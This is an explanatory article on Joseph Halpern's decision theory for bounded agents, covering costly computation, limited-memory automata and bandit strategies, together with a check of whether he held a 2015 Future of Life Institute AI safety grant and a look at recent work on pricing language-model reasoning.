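# Joseph Halpern's decision theory for bounded agents and the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants

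## Who Halpern was and what the funding record shows

Joseph Halpern (1953–2026) was a computer scientist at Cornell University who studied how agents, human or artificial, should reason and decide when their knowledge, time or memory is limited. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded grants for AI safety research. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, summarises 37 awards and names one lead investigator for each. Halpern is not among them, although he is sometimes named as a grant recipient.

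One award did go to Cornell. The institute recommended $24,950 for Bart Selman, a colleague of Halpern's in computer science, for a project titled "Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity". Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Selman proposed to use it to predict whether, and how quickly, AI could go from human-level to superhuman ability in different kinds of thinking. Halpern could plausibly have contributed to such a project, so the rest of the record is worth checking.

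### The 2015 programme

The programme grew out of the institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk pledged $10 million afterwards, and the institute offered $6 million of it in a call for proposals. Nearly 300 applicants responded. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners and a total of about $7 million in grants. It reserved another $4 million of Musk's money for later work, hence the $11 million in the headline.

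The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Another reason for the grant was that Musk's money had to be paid out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so any one-year or two-year project would have left part of the budget unspent.

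The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the grant total as $7.1 million, while its later programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. A missing grant to Halpern probably does not explain the gap, since both totals come with the same count of 37 recipients, and the annual report lists a name and an amount for each.

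Selman's award of $24,950 was the second smallest, ahead of only Kaj Sotala's $20,000. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Budgets were small partly because the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Even so, Selman's award was little money for several professors to share.

### Could Halpern have been a co-investigator?

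The 2015 announcement lists one name per award, so it doesn't rule out other people on a project. Selman's project also included his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes and Ryan Williams, who was moving from Stanford to MIT. Neither is listed beside his award, but both are named with him on the opening slide of Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017), *Scaling-up AI Systems*. Halpern is not named beside the award or on the slide.

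The slides also show that by January 2017 the project had moved some way from the original proposal. Selman and colleagues were now studying whether people could understand what very capable machines do. They started from earlier work on automated reasoning, where a few dozen "backdoor" variables can often explain the behaviour of a problem with millions of variables. A machine could report those variables as its explanation. Their test case was an 8-gigabyte computer proof from 2014 about sequences of +1s and −1s. A sequence of 1,160 terms can keep the sums of certain sub-sequences between −2 and +2, but a sequence of 1,161 terms cannot. No human can read a proof that long, but Selman and colleagues conjectured that a version short enough for people to follow probably exists. This work did not need Halpern's decision theory, though it also concerned what limited minds can manage.

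Two other pages about the award support the same conclusion. *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) combines the project summary with an interview and a list of workshops, and does not mention Halpern. The institute's later database entry, *Scaling-up AI Systems* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), lists Selman as the only primary investigator.

An unnamed partner in a grant might also appear as an author on its papers. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists papers from the programme, over 40 by the institute's count, with the responsible grant recipient beside each. Halpern wrote none of them, and the institute credited none to Selman's award. This is decent evidence that Halpern was not an unnamed partner in the first year and a half, but the list doesn't cover later papers.

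ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* has summary figures from the institute's tax filings for 2014 to 2024, including revenue, expenses and officers' pay but no grantees. The institute made its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which a charity pays out money on the donor's advice. The institute told its supporters that it had spent $2.9 million in 2015, mostly on research grants, but its tax filing for that year shows total expenses of only $1,704,686. Some of the grant money presumably went through the fund without passing through the institute's own books, so even a complete list of payments from the institute might be missing some recipients.

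Outsiders also can't tell whether Halpern applied and was rejected, since GiveWell wrote that it could not share rejected proposals. Selman could have passed some of his $24,950 to Halpern without public notice, but the institute's announcement, its two annual reports and its pages on Selman's project contain no sign of such a payment. Evidence of one would have to come from the project's budget or from a paper in which Halpern thanked the institute.

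### The Berkeley grant

Halpern does have a documented link to AI safety funding through a different grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy listed seven people as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" but did not specify who held which role. Selman and Halpern were the two from Cornell.

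The amount of the money that reached Cornell is not public. Open Philanthropy published Russell's estimate of what the centre could spend ($1.5 million to $2 million in the first year) and the approximate size of his other grants, but no breakdown by university. The grant went to Berkeley, and Halpern's inclusion in the list of collaborators does not establish that he received a particular sum or that the grant paid for a particular paper.

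The two grants would be easy to confuse. Open Philanthropy put money into both, and Selman appears in both. Russell led the Berkeley centre and also held one of the larger 2015 awards, $342,727, which Open Philanthropy counted among his existing funds when it made the Berkeley grant. Part of his 2015 project concerned how an agent should balance time spent deliberating against the need to act, which is very close to a question Halpern had worked on for years. Someone who remembered "Cornell", "Russell" and "bounded agents" could attach a name to the wrong programme. This is a guess at how the credit arose, and no source confirms it.

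### Halpern's career

Halpern was born on 29 May 1953 and died of cancer in Ithaca, New York, on 13 February 2026, according to his obituary from Bangs Funeral Home and The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026). Before his doctorate in mathematics, he ran the mathematics department of a secondary school in Bawku, Ghana, for two years. He joined Cornell in 1996 and chaired its computer science department from 2010 to 2014. His best-known paper, written with Yoram Moses, was about what the separate parts of a computer network can know about one another. It won the Gödel Prize in 1997 and the Dijkstra Prize in 2009, according to *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026), a tribute on the blog Computational Complexity. He moved between fields more than most, and once told economists at Princeton that he was a mathematician by training, called himself a computer scientist, and was there to discuss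 a subject that mostly philosophers study. His later work included formal definitions of blame and intention, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), and of blame within groups, in Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019).

Halpern's work on knowledge helps explain his work on decisions. He helped develop a model in which the possible states of the world are grouped for each agent, so that states the agent cannot tell apart are in the same group. The agent knows a fact if it is true in every state in the group that contains the actual state. For example, if I draw a card from a full deck and look at it without showing you, I know which card I hold, but you know only that it is one of 52.

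In this model, a fact that follows logically from another holds in every state where the other holds. An agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the chain of reasoning. For example, an agent who knows the rules of chess also knows the best move in every position. Real players don't, because although the rules determine the best move, players lack the time to work it out.

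### Expected utility and agents who cannot maximise it

The standard theory of decision has the same blind spot. It tells an agent to list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and give each outcome a number, its utility, for how good that outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) × u(a, s)

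Here a is an action, s is a state of the world, Pr(s) is the probability of s, u(a, s) is the utility of taking a in s, and the sum is over all states. On this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest total. According to Thomas Dietterich's project summary in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 announcement, AI researchers have built systems this way since the 1980s.

A driver has two ways home and cares only about getting there soon. The motorway takes 20 minutes if it is clear, which has probability 0.8, and 60 if it is jammed. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, so the driver should take it.

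Suppose the driver's phone already holds sensor readings from which the driver can work out whether the motorway is jammed. A driver who could do this instantly would take the motorway when it was clear and the back road otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes. If the calculation takes five minutes, the average rises to 27, which is still less than the 28 minutes expected without it. If it takes more than six minutes, the driver does better to set off without calculating; at seven, for example, the average is 29.

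The formula on its own does not account for those minutes. The driver has all the relevant data in both cases, and the theory assumes the driver already knows whatever follows from the data. It would therefore recommend the 22-minute policy to a driver who cannot carry it out.

A resource-bounded agent is a decision maker with limited time, memory or computing power, which includes every person and every machine. Such an agent often needs far longer than a few minutes to work out the best choice. A courier with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer checking a billion orders every second would take about 77 years to try them all. Better methods handle 20 stops easily, but in the worst case every known method that guarantees the best route slows down sharply as stops are added. Owain Evans, another 2015 grantee, wrote in his project abstract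 that finding the best sequence of actions is intractable in complex environments and that people rely on very rough approximations.

Memory is also limited. The driver needs some basis for the 0.8 in the sum, perhaps years of journeys. A driver who remembers only the last few may be badly wrong about it, and more thinking time would not recover the forgotten ones.

Treating the theory as an ideal that real agents should approximate as closely as they can is reasonable for some purposes, but it doesn't help the driver decide whether to start calculating at all. An agent that always tries to get closer to the ideal will sometimes spend seven minutes in the car park calculating how to save six. Adding "calculate first" to the list of actions helps, but the agent must then compare more options, which also takes time. Halpern and several co-authors made the agent's limits part of the decision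 problem, either by reducing its payoff for the computation it uses or by restricting how much it can remember, and then asked what the best available choice would be.

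## Decisions when computation has a cost

One way to make an agent take its limits into account is to assign a cost to computation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did this for games in 1986. In his model, each player picks a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) to play for them, and machines with more states cost more. He returned to the idea in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2018), where players of a repeated game want simple strategies as well as high payoffs.

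Halpern and Rafael Pass, a colleague at Cornell, generalised this in two ways. Their agent can choose any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The computational cost depends on the input as well as the machine, since the same program can take much longer on some inputs than on others.

### The model

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, applied the idea to a single decision maker. The agent chooses a machine M instead of an action. The machine receives an input t, which holds the agent's starting information, and its output is the action the agent takes. A complexity function, a rule giving the cost of running a chosen program on a given input, then puts a price on the run. Halpern and Pass leave the rule open. It might count steps or memory, or reflect how hard the program is to think of. The agent's utility depends on the state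 of the world, the input, the output and the price, so the expected utility of a machine is:

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

Here O(M, s, t) is the output of M on input t in state s, C(M, s, t) is the cost of that run, and the sum is over all pairs of state and input. The agent picks the machine with the highest total. For example, the driver in the car park now compares three programs: "take the motorway", "take the back road", and "work out whether the motorway is jammed, then pick". The cost of the third program is the time spent calculating.

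Halpern and Pass include states in their model that are mathematically impossible, such as one in which 91 is prime or a program finishes sooner than it really does. Ordinary probability theory gives "91 is prime" a probability of zero, because 91 is 7 × 13, but an agent who hasn't checked may be unsure. The agent's probabilities over these states represent its doubts about mathematics and its own programs, so the model doesn't assume that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows.

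### When it is better not to answer

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives an example in which someone hands you a long odd number and asks whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs you $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, you should work out the answer, however long the number is.

Suppose that running a fully reliable test costs c dollars. The test earns 2 − c and declining earns 1, so declining is better if the test costs more than $1. A test that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1000(1 − p) − c on average, which beats declining only if c is less than 1002p − 1001. At 99.95% accuracy, the test is worth running only if it costs less than about 50 cents. Below about 99.9%, declining is better even if the test is free.

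To see which numbers are too long, suppose you have no computer and each division by hand takes 4 cents' worth of your time. A dollar buys 25 divisions, enough to try every odd prime up to 101 and so determine whether any odd number below 10,609 is prime. Confirming that a larger number is prime costs more than the extra dollar you would earn.

A better program than one that declines every long number would try a few small primes, answer "not prime" if one of them divides the number, and otherwise decline. A long odd number picked at random is divisible by 3 with probability 1/3, so the first division costs 4 cents for a one-in-three chance of an extra dollar. Each further prime q has a 1/q chance of dividing the number, which makes it worth 4 cents to try up to q = 23. This program answers about two-thirds of the time and earns about $1.51 on average. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) likewise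 point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that an agent may reasonably prefer a "quick-and-dirty" program to one that is always right but slow.

It matters whether the agent chooses a program before or after it sees the number. Once it has seen the number, either a program that only prints "prime" or one that only prints "not prime" would give the correct answer with almost no computation, but the agent doesn't know which. Halpern and colleagues handle this either by having the agent choose before it sees the number, or by using the impossible states to represent its doubt about which program is right.

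### Stopping early and disagreeing

Psychologists have found that people tend to give early evidence too much weight, and that many ignore new information once they feel sure enough. Halpern and Pass show that an agent can behave similarly when taking in evidence slightly reduces its utility. Their agent has to guess a hidden value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, each of which matches the hidden value with a fixed probability above one half. Each signal it reads subtracts from its utility, and a correct guess adds 1. As the agent becomes more confident, another signal is less likely to change its guess. Eventually, reading another signal would lower its expected utility, so the agent ignores the rest.

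For example, if each signal is right 70% of the time and reading one reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02, the best rule is to stop once one value leads by three signals. The agent is then about 93% sure, after reading about six signals on average.

The same rule can leave two people with opposite beliefs. Suppose one person has seen one signal for 0, the other has seen one signal for 1, and both now face the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first person has a lead of three for 0 after two signals and stops reading. The second reads all six and ends with a lead of three for 1. Each is now 93% sure that the other is wrong, though neither has made a mistake with the probabilities.

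This accounts well for people who stop reading, but less well for people who read everything and still give too little weight to the later part, because the agent gives equal weight to every signal it reads.

Halpern and Pass also offer an explanation for people's preference for keeping what they already have. When Harvard introduced new health plans, older staff who already had a plan were much less likely to choose the new ones than new staff were. Someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the effort.

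Halpern and Pass concede in *Algorithmic Rationality* that they can make any computable strategy optimal by assigning high enough costs to all the others. This invites the objection that the right costs can explain anything. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a bother. That is true, but the explanation is only as good as the evidence for the cost, which researchers have to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Halpern and Pass suggest experiments to do this but do not run any in the paper.

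### What information is worth

In standard decision theory, the value of information is the expected utility of the agent's best choice after learning it, averaged over what the agent might learn, minus the expected utility of the agent's best choice now. This definition gives odd results when the information only makes a calculation easier.

Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number worth $1,000,000 to an agent, locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. The agent has time to try only 2^20 combinations, about a million, and someone offers to sell it the first 20 digits. Without them, it has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, worth about 95 cents. With them, it has time to try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed, so the digits are worth almost the full million. The standard calculation values them at zero because they contain no information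 about the secret.

The same definition measures the value of a better algorithm. Halpern and Pass consider a version of the prime question where a correct answer earns 10, declining earns 1, and the number is below 2^40. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, learning a fast and reliable test is worth close to 9 to an agent who would otherwise mostly decline. If someone picks the number at random, the test is worth very little, since "not prime" is right about 96% of the time.

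Even a helpful informant may be worthless to an agent if using the help takes too much computation. An agent who earns 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100 can find it with seven yes-or-no questions, so a conversation with someone who will answer them is worth 99. But if the informant will reveal the number only after the agent factors the product of two large primes, and factoring takes too much computation to be worthwhile, the value of the conversation falls to zero or close to it.

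### Two games with costly computation

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Every game with finitely many players and moves has one if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, both players choose each option a third of the time.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors played by programs, with a cost of 1 for a program that always makes the same choice and 2 for one that randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any random mixture, and it costs 1 less, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed choices, at least one could win by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. The same result holds whenever the three fixed choices cost the same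 and randomising costs more.

The problem can arise even when randomising has no direct cost. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and the players have only fair coins. A program that always stops within a set number of tosses can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because all its probabilities are fractions whose denominators are powers of two.

Halpern and Pass also proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free, the players choose among finitely many deterministic machines and random mixtures of them, the set of possible inputs is finite, and the game's probabilities and payoffs are computable. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) found games that have no equilibrium when computation is free but the players' running time is strictly limited. They compared the situation to an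 arms race for faster algorithms.

The second game is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets −3; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Defecting is always better in a single round. If the players know that there will be exactly N rounds, they should also defect in every round, although real players often cooperate. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both should defect. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

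Halpern and Pass explain this by assuming that using memory lowers a player's payoff. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each player sees that move, so tit for tat needs no memory. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for a gain of 2. But this requires counting the rounds, which takes memory.

The result holds only if the game has more than two rounds and later payoffs count for less. Halpern and Pass multiply the payoff in round m by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1. If the charge for using memory in an N-round game is at least 2δ^N, the last-round gain is no larger than the charge, and it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat. With δ = 0.9, a charge of about 0.24 is enough for 20 rounds, and about 0.01 is enough for 50. In a short game, a small charge may not be enough.

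The penalty for using memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since constant defection needs no memory either and is still an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass propose testing their explanation with a visible counter of the rounds left. If the effort of remembering the round number is what stops people from defecting at the end, the counter should change how they play.

### Who chooses the machine?

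Finding the best machine also takes computation, which the model does not count. In the prime example, working out that 23 was the right place to stop took more effort than the eight divisions it avoided or required. An agent that accounted for this work would have to choose a method for choosing the machine, then a method for choosing that method, and so on without end.

The economist Barton Lipman took up this objection in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). He followed the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond, and showed that it leads to a model of all the options the agent perceives, including every way of refining its perceptions, in which the agent must choose the option it perceives as best. So it isn't contradictory to assume that a limited agent chooses an optimal procedure. This answers the logical objection but is little help to someone who has five minutes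 to decide which program to run.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their model suits players with enough experience to know how every machine behaves on every relevant input. They also let the agent assign probabilities to claims such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps" without counting the computation this takes. Counting it is difficult, because an agent that hasn't computed those probabilities yet has no expected utility to maximise. They sketch a remedy in which the agent starts with a few machines it understands, and one of its options is to "think", which may produce more machines or better estimates. It can stop thinking and act at any time. They present this remedy as a plan for future work.

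*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for AI safety research, mentions Halpern and Pass in a related criticism. Estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, since making them consistent also takes computation. An agent unsure whether two complicated statements are equivalent may give them different probabilities, although equivalent statements should have the same one. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't assume that the agent has worked everything out. Their agent keeps testing hypotheses about which choices bring high rewards, and follows those whose choices yield the predicted rewards.

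Stuart Russell, who later led the Berkeley centre, had already suggested moving the choice from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program bounded optimal if it is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. In their notation, the best program is the l that maximises V(l, M, E), where M is now the hardware, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the average utility of the outcomes when l runs on M. The agent need not know the utility function, let alone maximise it.

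This differs from what Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality, which requires the agent to find the best deliberation for each decision. They point out that finding it is often harder than solving the original problem. A chess computer that spent its turn working out the best way to search for a move would lose on time. But a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can run only a finite number of different programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

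One of Russell and Subramanian's simple cases is mathematically almost the same as Halpern and Pass's model. The designer has several decision procedures, each with a known quality q and running time t, and each second of waiting reduces the value of the result by c. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct.

Bounded optimality still requires someone to find that procedure. But the designer can do the search once, before the agent has to act, and the agent can use the result in all its later decisions. Working out where to stop dividing isn't worth the effort for a single number, but it is well worth it for 10,000 of them. This is also the most convincing way to read Halpern and Pass. Their model works well for a designer, or for a person with long experience of the same kind of problem, but much less well for someone meeting a problem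 for the first time.

Russell and Subramanian's proofs cover only very simple agents, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complicated ones. So they proposed a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would make it perform as well as any other program on all sufficiently complex problems.

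### Pricing the reasoning of language models

Many language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers charge for this text by the token, a short piece of text, which makes the cost of reasoning unusually easy to measure. In 2024, De Sabbata and colleagues introduced a training method, also described in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), that rewards a model for how much its reasoning raises the log probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. Models trained this way write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) uses a similar calculation to evaluate models, and finds that the best point to stop reasoning comes earlier as the penalty for computation rises.

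In Halpern and Pass's terms, the complexity function counts tokens and the utility function subtracts a penalty for them. Yet this research mostly credits other people. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, trace the idea of treating computation as a decision back to 1991 work by Russell and Eric Wefald. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites Russell and Subramanian, while *MetaCtrl* (2026) draws on the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, do not cite Halpern. The resemblance probably comes from a shared source, since both Halpern and Russell credit the statistician I. J. Good with early work on the costs of deliberation. Training with a penalty per token is closer to bounded optimality, because the developer does the optimising.

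Current models are not very good at deciding for themselves how to spend computation. Fan and colleagues gave seven models exams with a single token budget for all the questions and a point value shown for each. The models largely answered the questions in the order given, and the correlation between a question's value and the effort spent on it was at most 0.11. Most of these models were small, but *R³-Bench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in flagship models. When the six models it tested changed strategy, only one responded sensibly to new evidence and the remaining budget more than half the time.

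In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to skip problems not worth attempting, much like declining the prime question. The training raised scores under tight computation budgets.

Sun and colleagues studied the effort settings that let users get more reasoning from a model. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. When models were asked to choose a setting from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random. This is the regress problem in practice, because judging how hard a task is can take much of the work of doing it.

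Sun and colleagues got better results with a simple rule, which was to start each task at the lowest setting and move to the highest only if the answer failed a check. For all eight models and on every benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. It also cut the median cost by 25% on competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Users don't have to predict how difficult a task is, but they need a reliable way to check the answer, which many don't have.

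## Decisions with limited memory

The other way to model a limited agent is to restrict how much it can remember but not how much it can compute. The game theorist Abraham Neyman did this in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1985), where each player must use a finite automaton with a limited number of states.

An automaton starts in one of its states and follows two rules. One rule gives its action in each state, and the other gives its next state, based on the current state and what has just happened. The current state is its only record of the past. For example, tit for tat needs two states, "cooperate" and "defect". It starts in "cooperate", and after each round it moves to the state that matches the opponent's last move. If the opponent cooperates, defects and then cooperates again, the automaton cooperates in the first two rounds,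 defects in the third and cooperates in the fourth.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to tit for tat is to defect only in the last round. An automaton needs a separate state for each round to do this. With fewer states, it would return to an earlier state before the last round and keep repeating the same moves. With the payoffs given earlier, a player with fewer states can do no better against tit for tat than to cooperate in every round.

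Neyman's result also covers much larger automata, according to his later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. In a long enough game, players can get almost the full payoff from cooperation in equilibrium, even if the number of states is the cube of the number of rounds. If the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a high enough rate, the players defect in every round, as they would with unlimited memory.

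### A fixed fact and noisy evidence

The economist Andrea Wilson applied automata to a single decision in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003). Much like Halpern and Pass's reader of signals, her agent must judge whether a claim is true from signals that are each right with probability ρ, above one half. In Wilson's model the signals are free, but in each period there is a small probability that the process stops and the agent has to guess.

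With unlimited memory, the agent would count the signals on each side. An agent with N states can't, because the count can exceed any fixed number. Wilson worked out the best automaton with three or more states for a process that is likely to last a long time. Its states form a line from 1, where the agent is surest that the claim is false, to N, where it is surest that the claim is true. The agent starts in the middle, moves up one state after a signal for the claim, and moves down one after a signal against it. At either end, each contrary signal has only a small chance of moving it back towards the middle.

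Suppose two people have four states each. The first starts in state 2, leaning towards "false", and the second starts in state 3, leaning towards "true". Both see one signal against the claim and then two for it. The first person moves down to state 1 and very probably stays there, ignoring the other two signals. The second moves down to 2, then up to 3 and 4. Both are now surer of their original opinion, although they saw the same evidence.

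The agent sometimes leaves the end states, where it is most confident, because otherwise an unlucky start would be permanent. Suppose the agent has three states, signals are correct 70% of the time, and the claim is true. Moving from the wrong end to the correct end takes two signals for the claim, so the chance of this is proportional to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance of moving the other way is proportional to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the agent rarely leaves the ends, it spends almost no time in the middle and about 0.49/0.58, or 84%, of its time at the correct end. An agent that never left the ends would be stuck with its first signal and would be right only 70% of the time.

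Wilson's general formula for the probability of a correct guess, when the process lasts a very long time, is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N − 1))

With five states and 70% signals, the agent can be right only about 97% of the time, however much evidence it sees. An agent with unlimited memory could get arbitrarily close to 100% with enough evidence.

This automaton reproduces several biases that psychologists have found in people. In the short run, early signals count more than late ones because they can carry the agent to an end state where it ignores the rest. Over a much longer series, the agent eventually leaves the first end state it reached, and the latest signals count most. If signals vary in strength, the agent responds only to the strongest kind on each side, so no amount of moderate evidence has any effect. Unlike Halpern and Pass's agent, Wilson's receives all the evidence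 but gives too little weight to some of it.

Wilson compares the two-person example with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it does, and the opponents became more convinced that it doesn't. The automaton fits this result, but it also implies that the order of the evidence matters. If the same three signals arrive with the two favourable ones first, both people in the example end up in state 4. If people instead dismiss studies whose conclusions they dislike, the order should matter much less.

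### When the fact can change

Many decisions, such as whether to keep money in the stock market, depend on conditions that change. In *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012) model this with a world that switches between good and bad with a small probability π in each round. The agent chooses between a safe action, which always has a payoff of 0, and a risky one, which has a positive payoff x_G in good times and a negative payoff x_B in bad times. The agent never sees its payoff. After a risky action it receives one of several signals, some of which are more likely in good times and others in bad. After a safe action it receives no signal, so an agent that always played safe would never find out that conditions had improved.

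Their automaton has states numbered from 0 to N. In state 0 it plays safe, and in every other state it takes the risky action. The rules for moving between states are:

- From state 0, it moves to state 1 with a fixed probability, in order to explore.
- From any higher state, a strong good signal moves it up one state with some fixed probability, unless it is already at the top.
- A strong bad signal moves it down one state, again with some fixed probability.
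- It ignores all weaker signals.

Unlike Wilson's automaton, this one doesn't linger at the ends, because it has to notice when the world changes.

The world is good half the time, so even an agent that always knew its current condition could average only x_G/2. Halpern and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, the automaton's average payoff approaches x_G/2 as N grows, as long as changes become rare quickly enough that Nπ goes to zero. This gives the automaton time to move through its states between changes. The probability of exploring must be small, because exploring in bad times loses money, but much larger than π, so that the agent doesn't miss most of the good times.

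Small automata also do fairly well. Halpern and colleagues ran simulations with π = 0.001, a payoff of 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and four signals. The signals had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times and the reverse in bad times, and the automaton responded only to the first and last. With the best exploration probability, an automaton with five states earned more than 0.4 per round, out of a possible 0.5, and one with two states earned more than 0.15. Always choosing the same action, or choosing at random, earns 0 on average.

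The two-state result is easy to check by hand. The automaton leaves the risky state with probability 0.1 in good times and 0.4 in bad times, and the best probability of exploring is 0.2. It takes the risky action in two-thirds of good rounds and one-third of bad ones, so its average payoff is (2/3 − 1/3)/2, or about 0.17. This is a slight overestimate because it ignores the delay after each change.

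Halpern and colleagues compared the automaton with people's behaviour in experiments by Erev, Ert and Roth, who had held a contest to predict how people choose between safe and risky options. In the winning model, people explore occasionally, tend to repeat their last action, and rely on a small sample of past observations. The automaton does all three. However, the match is only qualitative, and other models with these features could presumably match people's behaviour too.

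### Choosing among slot machines

In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern (2020) turned to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In their version, each machine has a fixed probability of paying 1 and otherwise pays 0. The gambler has to spend some plays finding a good machine, but every play on a bad one costs money.

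They first proved that, apart from some special cases, no finite automaton can do as well in the long run as always playing the best machine. If the automaton eventually settles on one machine for good, it must do so after a finite run of results, and an unlucky run can make it settle on the wrong one. If it never settles, every state carries some chance of playing an inferior machine on this play or the next, and because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is above zero. The average loss therefore never approaches zero over time, although an automaton with more states can make it as small as the gambler likes.

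Liu and Halpern's own strategy starts with a very high target, or "aspiration level", for how often a machine should pay. The gambler tests one machine at a time against an imaginary machine that pays at the target rate, and keeps a running score. If the target is 80%, a win adds a point with probability 0.2 and a loss subtracts a point with probability 0.8, so the score tends to rise if the machine beats the target and fall if it doesn't. The gambler plays the machine forever if its score reaches +20, and moves on to the next machine if it reaches −3. If every machine fails, the gambler lowers the target by one percentage point and tests them all again.

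The thresholds are uneven because accepting a machine is final, while a rejected machine can get another chance. With an 80% target, a machine that pays 70% of the time has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching +20 before −3. If reaching +3 were enough, the chance would be 1 in 6. But the gambler also has an 87% chance of rejecting a machine that exactly meets the target, and may not return to it until the target has fallen.

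Liu and Halpern simulated the aspiration strategy with 50 machines and compared it with three others. It began with a quick, rough search for a realistic target. In an elimination tournament, the gambler plays two machines alternately, drops the worse one and tests the winner against the next machine. The ε-greedy strategy mostly plays the machine with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. Thompson sampling picks machines according to each one's current probability of being the best. The last two need unlimited memory because they keep exact records for every machine.

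| Strategy | States | Expected shortfall after 50,000 plays, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | unlimited | 0.3 |
| Elimination tournament | about 100,000 | 0.7 |
| Aspiration level | 115,000 | 0.8 |
| ε-greedy | unlimited | 2.5 |

The shortfall is the difference between the success rates of the best machine and the machine chosen. In separate tests of the aspiration strategy, cutting the number of target levels from 100 to 50, which halved the number of states to 57,500, raised the shortfall from 0.7 points to 2. Using 500 levels, or 575,000 states, reduced it only to 0.65. Liu and Halpern describe this as a graceful decline, though 57,500 states is still a lot. They thank an "Open Philosophy Foundation", presumably Open Philanthropy, for part of their funding, and do not mention the Future of Life Institute.

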